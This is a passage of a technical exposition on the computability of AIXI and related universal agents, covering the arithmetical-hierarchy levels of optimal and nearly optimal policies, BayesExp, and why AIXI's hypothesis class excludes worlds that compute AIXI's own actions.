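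Ratios of M̄, like ratios of M, lose this one-sidedness, so the conditional probabilities rise to Δ⁰₃. Dividing M̄(x) by a single constant has the same effect, because the estimates of both fall and their quotient can move either way.

To show that M̄ really lies outside Δ⁰₂, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine for the purpose. They start from a set A that is Π⁰₂ but not Δ⁰₂, such as the set of numbers n for which the nth program prints forever. For each n, let pₙ be a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, and then prints another zero whenever the nth program prints a symbol. The output of pₙ is endless exactly when n is in A. The new machine has three rules:

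- If the input is n + 1 ones followed by a zero, it runs pₙ.
- If the input is 00 followed by a program p, it runs p on an ordinary universal machine.
- If the input is 01 followed by p, it does the same but inverts every bit of the output.

The second and third rules together treat every string and its inverse alike, so for n = 3 they contribute equally to M̄(11110) and M̄(00001). The only other contribution comes from p₃, which has a five-bit input and therefore probability 1/32. M̄ counts p₃ only if its output never ends, so M̄(11110) exceeds M̄(00001) by 1/32 if 3 is in A, and the two are equal otherwise.

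If M̄ were limit computable, a program could approximate this difference for any n. It could answer "yes" whenever its current estimate was above half the possible gap, and it would eventually settle on the right answer. That would put A in Δ⁰₂, contrary to assumption. The argument fails for M because p₃ contributes to M as soon as it has printed 11110, whether or not it stops later.

The proof does not rule out that M̄ is limit computable for some other universal machine. In 2015 Leike and Hutter wrote that they expected their lower bounds for M̄ and M̄_norm to hold for every universal machine, and the journal version lists this as an open question.

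### The optimal value

AIXI has to compare the values of its actions, which are no harder to approximate than M's predictions. The optimal value in an environment ν is a fraction. The numerator is the discounted reward from now on under the best choices, weighted by the probability of the whole history that leads to it. The denominator is the probability of the percepts so far times Γₜ, the remaining discount weight.

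For every environment in AIXI's class, the optimal value is Δ⁰₂ if the discount function is lower semicomputable, meaning that computable estimates can approach it from below. The value is then a ratio of two lower semicomputable quantities. The denominator is lower semicomputable because the discount function is. For any finite horizon, the numerator is lower semicomputable because the environment's probabilities are, and this property survives multiplying by non-negative rewards, summing over finitely many percepts and taking the maximum over finitely many actions. Extending the horizon can only add reward, so the full numerator can also be approximated from below. The result applies to AIXI because the universal mixture ξ belongs to the class.

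AIMU, the agent that knows it is in an environment given by a true measure, has an easier task. Any lower semicomputable measure is computable, so if the discount function is also computable, a program can compute the optimal value by looking far enough ahead that the remaining discount weight is negligible.

### Why choosing an action costs a level

Suppose a program approximates the values of two actions, α and β, and always chooses the one with the higher estimate. Its estimate for β is always 0.5, while its successive estimates for α are 0.51, 0.499, 0.5001, 0.49999 and so on. If the true value of α is 0.6, its estimates will eventually stay above 0.5, and the program will settle on α. If both values are exactly 0.5, the estimates still converge, but the program may switch between the two actions forever.

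Either action would be correct in a tie, but the program has to settle on one. An ordinary program can't apply a rule such as "take α if the values are equal", because it can never confirm that they are equal. After a million stages, the estimates may differ by less than one part in a billion, but that could mean either a tie or a tiny advantage for β.

A program with a halting oracle can use the rule because it can compute both values to any accuracy. It starts with α and switches permanently to β if it ever confirms that β is strictly better. Its answer changes at most once, so the policy is limit computable relative to a halting oracle, which puts it in Δ⁰₃.

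Leike and Hutter prove more generally (Theorem 17) that if the optimal value is Δ⁰ₙ, some optimal policy is Δ⁰ₙ₊₁. The statement "β is strictly better than α" is Σ⁰ₙ, because it requires a number that separates the two values. Its negation, "α is at least as good as β", is Π⁰ₙ. With more than two actions, breaking ties in a fixed order requires statements of both kinds, and their combination is Δ⁰ₙ₊₁. AIXI and every other AINU (the optimal agent for a known environment in the class) therefore each have an optimal policy in Δ⁰₃, while AIMU has one in Δ⁰₂.

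All of the extra difficulty comes from distinguishing exact ties from very small differences, so an agent that accepts a small loss of value can avoid this difficulty and remain limit computable.

### An environment that makes the best action Π⁰₂-hard

Planning can be undecidable even for an agent that knows its environment, for example in Markov decision processes where the agent sees only part of the current state. AIXI's class of environments is more general, and Theorem 24 shows that it contains an environment in which AINU has to solve Π⁰₂-hard problems. AINU knows this environment completely, so none of the difficulty comes from learning.

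The proof works for any Π⁰₂ set. Let A again be the set of numbers n for which the nth program prints forever. The environment works as follows:

1. At each step, it flips a fair coin and shows the result as a 1 or a 0. The reward is 0. The number of ones before the first zero is n.
2. It also picks a number i, which the agent cannot see. The probability of i is 2^(−(i+1)), so 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has probability 1/4 and so on.
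3. If the agent takes β after the first zero, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step.
4. If it takes α, the environment runs the nth program until that program has printed i symbols. Then it gives a reward of 1 at every later step. If the program never prints that many, the environment hangs and the agent receives nothing more.

β always has value 1. If the nth program prints exactly three symbols, α succeeds when i is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so its value is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16. If it prints a million symbols, α falls short of 1 by less than 2^(−1,000,000). α has value 1 only if the program prints forever. An agent that takes α in ties therefore takes it exactly when n is in A, so anyone who could look up the agent's actions could decide membership in A.

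This proof depends on the tie-breaking rule. β is never worse than α, so always taking β after the first zero is also optimal, and a program can do that. Theorem 24 therefore shows that one optimal policy for this environment is Π⁰₂-hard, not that all of them are.

We can remove this dependence with a small change that Leike and Hutter do not make. We make the values of both actions depend on a search, so that α loses value exactly when n is in a Σ⁰₂ set P and β loses value exactly when n is in another Σ⁰₂ set Q. If P and Q do not overlap, an optimal policy must take β when n is in P and α when n is in Q, and can take either action otherwise.

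Now let P contain every program with a halting oracle that prints 0 and stops when given its own number, and let Q contain those that print 1 and stop. Suppose some optimal policy were limit computable. Then a program with a halting oracle could print 0 wherever the policy takes α and 1 wherever it takes β. If this program prints 0 when given its own number, it belongs to P, so the policy takes β and the program must print 1. If it prints 1, it belongs to Q, so the policy takes α and the program must print 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no optimal policy for this environment is limit computable, however it breaks ties.

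### Counting only the futures that never end

Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI defines value differently. Its iterative value function takes a horizon m, calculates the expected reward up to m, and then lets m grow:

$$W^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t,\dots,e_m}\nu(e_{1:m}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma(k)\,r_k$$

The recursive definition weights the reward at step k by the probability that the history reaches step k. Here the weight is the probability that the history reaches step m, which may be much later. As m grows, a reward keeps its weight only in histories that never end.

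Leike and Hutter use a simple environment to show how the recursive and iterative values differ. The agent's first action is either α, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, or β, which gives a reward of 0.01 followed by rewards of 0 forever. α has the higher recursive value, but its iterative value is 0 because no history that begins with α reaches step 2. The iterative agent therefore takes β and receives a hundredth of the available reward. The 0.01 could be replaced by any smaller positive number, so the fraction of reward lost can be arbitrarily close to 1.

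The iterative definition is a natural extension of game-tree search, where one looks ahead a fixed number of moves and then lets that number grow. The iterative and recursive definitions agree if the environment is a true measure, because histories then continue forever with probability one. They differ for AIXI because ξ is only a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive definition because the iterative agent fails to maximise expected reward and because the recursive definition is easier to approximate.

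A longer horizon can only raise the recursive value, but it can raise or lower the iterative value, because it adds new rewards and also removes histories that end before the new horizon. The iterative value is therefore Π⁰₂, and the optimal policy rises to Δ⁰₄. Even an ε-optimal policy for the iterative value is Δ⁰₃ rather than Δ⁰₂. M̄ also moves up a level in the arithmetical hierarchy because it too counts only sequences that continue forever.

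Agents that seek information instead of reward have a similar problem. The entropy of their predictions can fall as the horizon grows. Leike and Hutter show that the optimal policies of such agents are Δ⁰₃ when the horizon is finite and computable. When it is infinite and discounted, they can in general show only that the policies are Δ⁰₄.

For reward-seeking agents with a finite lifetime given as an input, Leike and Hutter obtain the same levels under both definitions of value. The calculation stops at the end of the lifetime, so it doesn't involve the limit that otherwise adds the extra level.

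The higher level is necessary for some environments. Theorem 30 modifies the environment of Theorem 24 so that β gives a reward of 1 as long as each search in a series succeeds, and the environment ends at the first failure. These rewards count toward the iterative value only if all the searches succeed. This adds another "for all" to the condition under which β is worth taking, so an iterative AINU that favours α in ties has to solve Σ⁰₃-hard problems.

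### Is AIXI limit computable?

The abstract of *On the Computability of AIXI* states that AIXI is not limit computable and therefore cannot be approximated using finite computation. The journal version and Leike's thesis repeat this. The theorems support it for the iterative definition, but the bounds for the recursive one are weaker. Leike and Hutter give these levels for optimal policies with an infinite horizon:

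| Agent | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU (known measure) | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₂ |
| AINU (known semimeasure) | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₄, Σ⁰₃-hard |
| AIXI (universal mixture) | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard |

The hardness results for AINU hold for particular environments, and those for AIXI hold for particular universal machines.

The proof for iterative AIXI, Theorem 31, avoids ties. Let A again be the set of programs that print forever, and take an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the observations have spelled out a number n. If the agent then takes α, it receives 1/2 at every later step. If it takes β, it receives 1 at every step for as long as the nth program keeps printing, and the environment ends if the program falls silent for good. (As before, the environment waits for each new symbol without using up any of the agent's steps.)

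Leike and Hutter then form a new mixture from ν with weight 1/2 and ξ with weight 1/8. This mixture is also universal, because it still gives positive weight to every environment in the class. Since ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to percepts up to the moment of choice, their relative weights have not changed by then.

If n is in A, ν contributes 1/2 to the value of β and 1/4 to the value of α. The ξ part can reduce this advantage by at most 1/8, so β is better by at least 1/8. If n is not in A, the iterative value of β in ν is 0, and α is better by at least 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimum therefore decides membership in A, so it is Π⁰₂-hard and cannot be limit computable.

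The construction does not work with the recursive value, which counts the rewards that β gives before the environment ends. If the nth program prints a million symbols and then nothing more, β still gives a million rewards of 1. With ordinary discounting, β may then be better than α even though n is not in A.

For recursive AIXI, Leike and Hutter prove only that the policy is Σ⁰₁-hard for some universal machine. The halting problem is also Σ⁰₁-hard but is limit computable, so this bound does not rule out a policy in Δ⁰₂. The table in Leike's 2016 thesis also gives Σ⁰₁-hardness as the lower bound and Δ⁰₃ as the upper bound.

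Theorem 24 does not fill the gap directly, because it is about an environment designed to produce exact ties. AIXI's mixture gives weight to every environment in the class, and the other environments will usually break the ties. If a universal machine produced ties for the best action after only finitely many histories, a finite table could record which action to take after each of them. After all other histories, the estimates would eventually identify the best action, so recursive AIXI would be limit computable for that machine.

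We can apparently force the ties by using the same idea as in the proof for M̄. We average ξ with a copy of itself in which α and β exchange their effects at the moment of choice, so the two actions have equal value at that moment. We then add an environment that imitates the average up to that point and afterwards behaves like the two-sided environment built from P and Q. The sum is again a universal mixture, and the difference in value between α and β comes entirely from the added environment. An optimal policy would then have to separate P from Q, which no limit-computable policy can do. Leike and Hutter do not give this argument, and like their own proof for iterative AIXI, it would establish the result only for a contrived machine.

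Their published open questions about agents also concern ties, although they ask about iterative AIXI:

- Is there a universal mixture for which the agent faces ties infinitely often? This would raise the lower bound.
- Is there one for which it faces only finitely many? This would reduce the upper bound.

The definition of an environment can matter as much as the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter's definition requires computable estimates that rise toward the probability of a whole sequence of percepts. An alternative is to require such estimates for the probability of each next percept given the history. Leike and Hutter note that this would not change the levels for AINU. For AIXI, however, the mixture over all such environments would no longer be lower semicomputable, and the proof that AIXI's optimal value is Δ⁰₂ depends on that property.

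## What is gained by accepting a nearly optimal policy?

An agent that accepts a small loss of value does not have to detect ties, and this makes a version of AIXI limit computable. A policy is ε-optimal if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the optimal value. Values lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.01 allows a loss of less than one per cent of the largest possible value.

Theorem 20 of Leike and Hutter states that if the optimal value is in Δ⁰ₙ, then some ε-optimal policy is too. Since AIXI's optimal value is in Δ⁰₂, AIXI has an ε-optimal policy in Δ⁰₂ for every positive ε, whichever universal machine defines the prior (their Corollary 21).

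### Rounding the values to a grid

The proof replaces exact values with rounded ones. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into steps of ε/2 and assigns each action the lowest grid point within ε/2 of the action's value. The policy then takes the action with the highest grid point, breaking ties by a fixed order of preference. Grid points are fractions with a known denominator, so a program can tell immediately whether two of them are equal.

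Suppose ε is 0.1, α has value 0.61 and β has value 0.64. Both actions get the grid point 0.60. If the fixed order favours α, the agent takes α and loses 0.03. The loss from this choice is always below 0.1, because each grid point is less than 0.05 from the value it represents.

This argument covers one choice, but a policy makes a choice at every step and the losses add up. If the discount constant is 0.99, the bound on the total loss is 100 times the bound for a single step. Leike and Hutter do not discuss this problem, but allowing a loss of ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, and ε/2^t at step t keeps the total below ε.

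Accepting a tolerance lowers each agent by one level:

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU (known measure) | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| AINU (known semimeasure) | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| AIXI | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| AIXI with iterative value | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |

As before, the hardness results hold for particular environments or particular universal machines.

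### An anytime algorithm with no stopping rule

The proof gives a formula for the policy. A program that converges to such a policy could work like this after a given history:

1. At stage k, run the approximation of the mixture ξ for k stages. This gives a lower estimate of the probability of every percept sequence up to k steps ahead.
2. For each available action, use these estimates to calculate the best discounted reward obtainable within k steps.
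3. Divide by the current estimate of the probability of the history so far, and by the remaining discount weight. The result is an estimate of the action's value.
4. Keep the action from the previous stage unless some other action's estimate is higher by more than half the tolerance. In that case, switch to the action with the highest estimate.
5. Output the action and go on to stage k + 1.

Step 4 ensures that the choice of action settles. Rounding to the grid doesn't guarantee this, because if a value is exactly ε/2 from a grid point, its estimates may move in and out of range forever, so the rounded value may never settle. With step 4, once every estimate is within an eighth of the tolerance of its limit, each switch of action must improve the true value by more than a quarter of the tolerance, which can happen only finitely many times. The final action is at most half the tolerance worse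 than the best one. If two actions are exactly tied, the program eventually stays with one of them without ever determining that they are tied.

The program is very slow. With two actions and two percepts, it has to evaluate 4^k sequences at stage k, which is about a trillion at stage 20. A more basic problem is that it never indicates that its answer is final. It may recommend α for a million stages, and then a program in the mixture that had printed nothing may print a symbol and make β better.

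AIMU does not have this problem if the discount function is computable, because a program can then calculate its values to within a chosen error and stop. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) call such functions "estimable" in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

No algorithm for a nearly optimal AIXI policy can always detect when its choice of action is final. If it could, it would compute the policy, and no computable policy is ε-optimal for AIXI unless ε is so large that every policy qualifies.

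### Is convergence without a known rate any use?

Leike and Hutter require any ideal agent to be limit computable. In their 2015 paper on AIXI, they wrote that a model that isn't would be "useless to guide practical research". *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, an earlier paper on Solomonoff's theory, gives a more modest reason for wanting some form of computability, namely to avoid "the (un)realm of non-constructive math".

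An ideal can pass this test and still give no practical guidance. If a program converges to the actions of an ε-optimal AIXI, so does a modified version that outputs random actions for the first 10^100 stages and then carries on as the original would. We therefore can't infer anything from convergence alone about how a program acts at any stage that a real machine could reach.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* makes a related objection. A program that computes Solomonoff's predictions in the limit need not get closer at each stage, so it is hard to see what a sensible method of approximation would be. If the prior is instead replaced with a computable probability measure, the diagonal argument shows that this measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A second approximation may give that sequence positive probability. A 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart implies that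 the second approximation then gives positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence. Solomonoff priors based on different universal machines almost surely come to agree, which is one of the main attractions of the original theory, and the approximations can lose this property.

One reply comes from Solomonoff, who described algorithmic probability as a "gold standard" for induction. A standard can help us compare methods even if nobody can apply it directly. Another reply is that limit computability is only a minimum requirement. It excludes some proposals, including iterative AIXI for some universal machines, even when the policy only has to be nearly optimal. If a proposal meets the requirement, then for any finite list of histories, the program eventually stops changing its answers.

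These replies justify rejecting ideals that are not limit computable, but they don't show that a limit-computable ideal can guide practice. An agent has to act at every step, and no program can always tell it when it has calculated for long enough. Anyone who builds an approximation therefore needs separate evidence that it works, such as an error bound or test results.

Limit computability is still a common standard. Wyeth and colleagues prove that all their strategies for Bayesian players in games are limit computable, using a limit-computable reflective oracle (an oracle that answers questions about programs that may call it). They describe computability theory as only a conceptual tool in that work.

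### A nearly optimal agent that solves the halting problem

Theorem 25 shows that for some universal machines, every policy close enough to AIXI's optimum must solve the halting problem. The proof reuses the construction for iterative AIXI with a simpler test. The environment ν again behaves like ξ until the observations encode a number n. Taking action α then gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. If the agent takes β instead, the environment runs the nth program. If that program halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every later step; if not, the environment hangs and the agent receives no further reward.

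Leike and Hutter use the same universal mixture as before,

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac18\,\xi$$

and the same arithmetic applies: β is better by at least 1/8 if the nth program halts, and α is better by at least 1/8 if it never does. With ε = 1/9, the agent can't afford the wrong action in either case. It takes β exactly when the nth program halts.

The gap is in fact larger, because the weights 1/2 and 1/8 add up to only 5/8, and conditioning on the history rescales them to 4/5 and 1/5. The difference in value is then at least 2/5 − 1/5 = 1/5, so the proof works for any ε up to 1/5.

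In this proof, the agent's difficulty comes from the values themselves, because a program that hasn't halted yet may still halt. The proof involves no ties, unlike the Π⁰₂-hardness proof for AINU.

### Which tolerances allow a computable policy?

Theorem 25 requires a specially built machine, while Theorem 23 holds for every universal machine but only for exactly optimal policies. The three results below extend the proof of Theorem 23 to cover much of the gap between the two theorems. Leike and Hutter do not publish these results.

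Leike and Hutter point out that ε can decrease to zero over time at any computable rate, so that the policy's value converges to the optimal value while the policy remains limit computable. To see that the policy is not computable, suppose that a computable policy π falls short of the optimum by less than εₜ at step t. In the environment μ from Theorem 23, the reward is 0 until the agent departs from π and 1 ever after.

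As the agent follows π in μ, the value of π under ξ goes to zero. The optimal value is less than this value plus εₜ, so it goes to zero too:

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_t) \;<\; V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) + \varepsilon_t \;\to\; 0$$

But departing from π is always worth at least the prior weight w(μ), which is a contradiction. AIXI with a shrinking tolerance is therefore limit computable for every universal machine but not computable for any. The proof uses only the history that π produces in μ.

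A computable policy can succeed if it only has to stay within a fixed tolerance of the optimum on the histories it can itself produce. For any computable policy π, let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. In the mixture ½ν + ⅛ξ, which we use again here, the two parts have relative weights 4/5 and 1/5 as long as the agent has followed π. Departing from π gains nothing in ν, and the gain in ξ contributes less than 1/5 after weighting. So π is within 1/5 of the optimum after every history that it can produce. Giving ξ less weight makes the tolerance as small as we like, but only for a universal machine built to favour π.

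**A fixed tolerance, on all histories.** The definition of ε-optimality also counts histories that the policy would never produce. Under that definition, no computable policy is ε-optimal for AIXI for any ε below 1, whichever universal machine we choose. (As in Theorem 23, the agent needs at least two actions and a discount function that always gives the future some weight.)

Let π be a computable policy, and suppose an environment with prior weight 2^(−20) gives reward 0 whenever the agent takes π's action and reward 1 whenever it takes any other. If the surprise of a percept is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability ξ assigned to it, then by dominance the total surprise in this environment is at most 20 bits, whatever the agent does.

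Suppose that after every history, some sequence of 459 actions produced results with a total surprisal of more than 0.01 bits under ξ. Joining 2,000 such sequences would then exceed the limit of 20 bits. So there is a history after which ξ assigns a probability above 99 per cent to the correct sequence of the next 459 rewards, whatever actions are chosen. With a discount constant of 0.99, all later steps together carry less than one per cent of the weight. After that history, ξ therefore assigns a value below 0.02 to following π and above 0.98 to always departing from it.

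Lowering the thresholds for surprise and discount weight brings the difference as close to 1 as we like, and the same argument works for other discount functions if the length of the sequences varies. Every policy meets a tolerance of 1. So if the agent must do well even from positions it would not have reached by itself, a larger ε never makes the problem computable in any useful sense.

### Agents that seek information

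The same method applies to agents that pursue knowledge instead of reward. An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose results it finds hard to predict. An information-seeking agent prefers actions that it expects to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. With a finite, computable horizon, both agents have limit-computable ε-optimal policies. With an infinite discounted horizon, Leike and Hutter show in general only that the agents have ε-optimal policies in Δ⁰₃.

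The entropy-seeking agent is known to be attracted to random noise because it is hard to predict, even when there is nothing to learn from it. The information-seeking agent avoids this weakness and also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

Both definitions use the normalised mixture, in which the probabilities of the next percept add up to one. Leike and Hutter give an example of what goes wrong without normalisation. The agent is in one of two equally likely environments. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept shows which environment the agent is in. Action β produces the same percept in both environments with probability 0.5. The environment ends if no percept arrives. Without normalisation, the entropy formula gives α about 0.432 and β 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. With normalisation, α scores one bit and β scores zero.

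### BayesExp and success in the true environment

An ε-optimal AIXI is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, but it may do badly in the true environment because it can explore too little. Weak asymptotic optimality guarantees performance in the true environment. It requires that, in every environment of a given class, the difference between the optimal value and the policy's value, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero with probability one. The agent may keep experimenting forever, even if the experiments lose reward, as long as they become rare. For example, if it experiments only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 experiments in the first million steps.

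Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp achieves this by adding information-seeking to AIXI. It uses a threshold εₜ that falls towards zero. Let Hₜ be the number of steps ahead that carry all but a fraction εₜ of the remaining discount weight. At step t, BayesExp calculates how much information it could expect to gain over the next Hₜ steps. If the expected gain is more than εₜ, it follows the best information-seeking policy for Hₜ steps. Otherwise it acts as AIXI does for one step.

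BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, so Leike and Hutter can place it only in Δ⁰₃, and they expect that it is not limit computable. Their Theorem 39 replaces the information-seeking policy with one that is optimal to within εₜ/2, and AIXI with a policy that is optimal to within 2^(−t). The result is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, provided that the thresholds are computable, never increase, and satisfy

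$$\varepsilon_t \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H_t}{t\,\varepsilon_t} \to 0$$

Testing whether the expected information exceeds εₜ could cause the tie problem again, since the two might be exactly equal. A program can avoid this by keeping its current decision while its estimate is between εₜ/2 and εₜ, with the other tolerances tightened to match.

The second condition limits the time spent exploring. Roughly, each exploration phase takes Hₜ steps and should gain more than εₜ of information. If the total information to be gained is limited, the number of phases is at most proportional to 1/εₜ, and the fraction of time they take is at most proportional to Hₜ/(tεₜ).

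Geometric discounting can meet this condition. With a constant of 0.99 and εₜ = 1/√t, Hₜ is 688 steps at t = 1,000,000 and the ratio is about 0.69. At t = 100,000,000, Hₜ is only 917 steps and the ratio is about 0.09. If the weight of step t is instead 1/t², the agent has to look about 9t steps ahead to cover 90 per cent of the remaining weight. The horizon then grows in proportion to the agent's age, and no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.

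No computable policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that gives reward 0 for the action the policy takes and 1 for any other. The policy always gets 0 there, while the optimal value is always 1, so its average shortfall stays at 1. Limit computability is therefore the lowest level at which such a policy can exist. Leike and Hutter's version of BayesExp reaches that level, but no rate is known for how quickly it calculates each action or improves over time.

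## Why does AIXI's hypothesis class exclude any world that contains AIXI?

AIXI's hypothesis class contains its beliefs but not its decisions. The universal mixture ξ, which represents these beliefs, is one of the environments in the class, so AIXI gives it a positive prior weight w(ξ). As a hypothesis, ξ describes a world generated by running a randomly chosen program, where shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

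Evidence never changes this weight, because updating compares a hypothesis's predictions with ξ's, and here they are the same. If w(ξ) is 2^(−100) at the start, it is still 2^(−100) after a million steps.

The class therefore contains a world that behaves as AIXI expects, but no world in which a machine prints AIXI's probabilities to whatever accuracy is requested, because ξ is not computable. At best, a machine in a computable world can print estimates that keep rising toward these probabilities, without ever indicating how far they are from the true values.

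AIXI chooses actions by comparing their expected values. Wyeth and Hutter attribute the gap between AIXI and its environments to the fact that AIXI does not sample its actions from its beliefs. They also note that a lower semicomputable policy acting in a lower semicomputable environment produces a lower semicomputable distribution over histories. An agent with such a policy would fit into the same class as its world, so AIXI's policy must be what excludes it.

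### From the whole policy to a single history

The usual argument for the exclusion, given in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, is that AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so an environment that runs another AIXI lies outside the class. This argument skips a step, because a policy can be non-computable even if its actions along each single history are computable. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, but an AIXI that is part of a world experiences only one of them.

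For example, suppose a policy takes action β when its observations so far are n ones followed by a zero and the nth program halts, and takes action α otherwise. Anyone who knew its action after every history could solve the halting problem. But along any one history it takes β at most once, so a trivial program can print its actions. The proof that some nearly optimal AIXI policies solve the halting problem also uses a separate history for each program, so it does not show that any single sequence of actions is uncomputable.

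The proof of Theorem 23, that no AIXI is computable, also shows that no program can print the actions AIXI takes in a world where the reward is always 0 and the observation never changes. This holds whichever universal machine defines the prior and however AIXI breaks ties. The proof's adversarial environment uses the policy only along the history in which every reward is 0. Let a\* = a\*₁a\*₂a\*₃… be AIXI's actions in the constant world. If a program printed a\*, a computable environment could give reward 0 while the agent's actions match a\* and reward 1 forever after the first mismatch. As in Theorem 23, AIXI would eventually expect more from departing from a\* than from continuing with it, which contradicts its optimality.

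Suppose an unrewarded AIXI began to alternate between α and β. One hypothesis in its class is that rewards will start as soon as it breaks the alternation, and nothing it observes while alternating counts against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis has weight 2^(−30), AIXI will break the pattern by the time it expects less than about a billionth of the maximum reward from continuing. The same is true of every other computable pattern. A computable pattern with a finite list of exceptions is still computable, so AIXI departs from each computable pattern infinitely often.

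The same proof covers any computable stream of percepts, even one that varies, as long as the stream does not depend on the agent's actions and all the rewards are 0 from some step onwards. Theorem 23's conditions on actions and discounting still apply.

### From the action sequence to the world

The agent could be in a world where it watches a second AIXI in this unrewarded position. At step t, the agent's percept shows a\*ₜ, whatever the agent does. This world is a deterministic measure because it gives probability 1 to the correct percepts and 0 to all others.

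Such a world cannot be lower semicomputable, so it is outside AIXI's class. If it were lower semicomputable, a program could approximate from below the probability of each possible first percept. Only the estimate for the correct percept would ever exceed one half, because the others have true probability 0. The program would print that percept, then repeat the process for each later step, and so print a\*. More generally, every lower semicomputable measure is computable, a fact that Leike and Hutter use elsewhere.

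We can also write the first AIXI's own world as one sequence of actions and percepts, a\*₁e₁a\*₂e₂…, which is a complete record of the agent and its surroundings. No program prints this record either, because we could then compute a\* by deleting the percepts.

Leike and Hutter state Theorem 23 for whole policies. They do not take the step from the policy to a\* or the step from a\* to the world, but both follow from their proof.

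### Could a random world produce the actions by luck?

Many environments in AIXI's class are random, and a random environment can match AIXI's actions by chance for a while. If there are two actions, flips of a fair coin reproduce the first ten terms of a\* with probability 1/1,024. We still have to rule out a random environment in the class that produces the entire sequence with positive probability.

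A 1956 theorem by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro rules this out. It states that if a randomised machine produces a particular infinite sequence with positive probability, then an ordinary program can print that sequence. *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (Rumyantsev and Shen, 2013) gives a short proof.

1. Let q(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A program can approximate q from below. Suppose the machine produces the sequence ω with probability 0.3.
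2. Along longer and longer beginnings of ω, q falls towards 0.3. At some point it is below 0.4. Write the beginning of ω up to that point into a new program.
3. The correct next symbol keeps the probability at 0.3 or more. All the other symbols together have less than 0.1, because the total is below 0.4.
4. The new program raises its estimates until one of the possible continuations exceeds 0.2. Only the correct one can. The program prints that symbol and repeats the search for the next one.

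The sequence ω is computable because a program with the right beginning of ω written into it exists, even if we don't know which beginning that is. Levin (1971) states this result in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, where a sequence is computable exactly when some semicomputable measure gives it positive probability.

This applies to AIXI's class because, for an agent that always takes α, every environment in the class becomes a lower semicomputable semimeasure over percepts. Since a\* is not computable, the probability that such an environment shows the agent the first t terms of a\* goes to zero as t grows. The class therefore excludes any world that would show this agent all of a\* with positive probability, however small.

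Chance can produce non-computable sequences. In the standard example, given in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014), an infinite series of fair coin flips is non-computable with probability one, because there are only countably many computable sequences and each has probability zero. However, AIXI's prior and tie-breaking rule determine one particular sequence, which chance cannot produce with positive probability.

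AIXI might instead break ties by flipping a coin, in which case its actions no longer form one predetermined sequence. A second result from Rumyantsev and Shen covers this case. They consider a closed set of sequences, meaning that any sequence outside the set has already gone wrong after finitely many symbols. If a randomised machine's output lies in such a set with probability one, the set contains a computable sequence. The sequences of actions that are optimal for an unrewarded AIXI form a closed set, because a sequence fails to be optimal only by containing a suboptimal action at some step. By the argument from Theorem 23, none of these sequences is computable. No randomised machine can therefore stand in for an AIXI that flips coins at ties, and the class excludes a world that displays its actions too. (Rumyantsev and Shen do not discuss AIXI; the application is a further derivation.)

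### Worlds with AIXI in them that stay in the class

The exclusion does not cover every world that contains an AIXI, because AIXI's hypothesis class describes an environment only by the probabilities of the percepts it gives the agent. If a second AIXI sits in a sealed room and its actions never affect what the agent perceives, the environment has the same description as one in which the room is empty.

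The exclusion applies only to worlds that have to generate AIXI's actions themselves, and an environment can display those actions without computing them. Wyeth and Hutter define a very simple environment that returns each of the agent's actions as its percept. Suppose a similar environment shows AIXI its latest action and always gives a reward of 0. By the argument above, AIXI's actions there are not computable, so AIXI observes a non-computable sequence. The environment is still computable because it receives each action as an input.

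Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, in which this distinction disappears. It treats actions and percepts as one sequence with a common explanation, so its hypotheses must account for the agent's own actions. The proof from Theorem 23 does not carry over directly, because joint AIXI's predictions do not dominate every environment in the original class. Wyeth and Hutter assume that the actions come from outside the class and analyse the worst case.

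Other exceptions depend on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that some priors force AIXI to behave like a given computable policy π. They call these dogmatic priors. Their Theorem 7 starts from any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0. It states that there is another universal mixture ξ′ for which π's action is the only optimal one after every history h that is consistent with π and satisfies

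$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon$$

The proof again mixes ξ with the environment ν that imitates ξ until the agent departs from π and then gives only zero rewards:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

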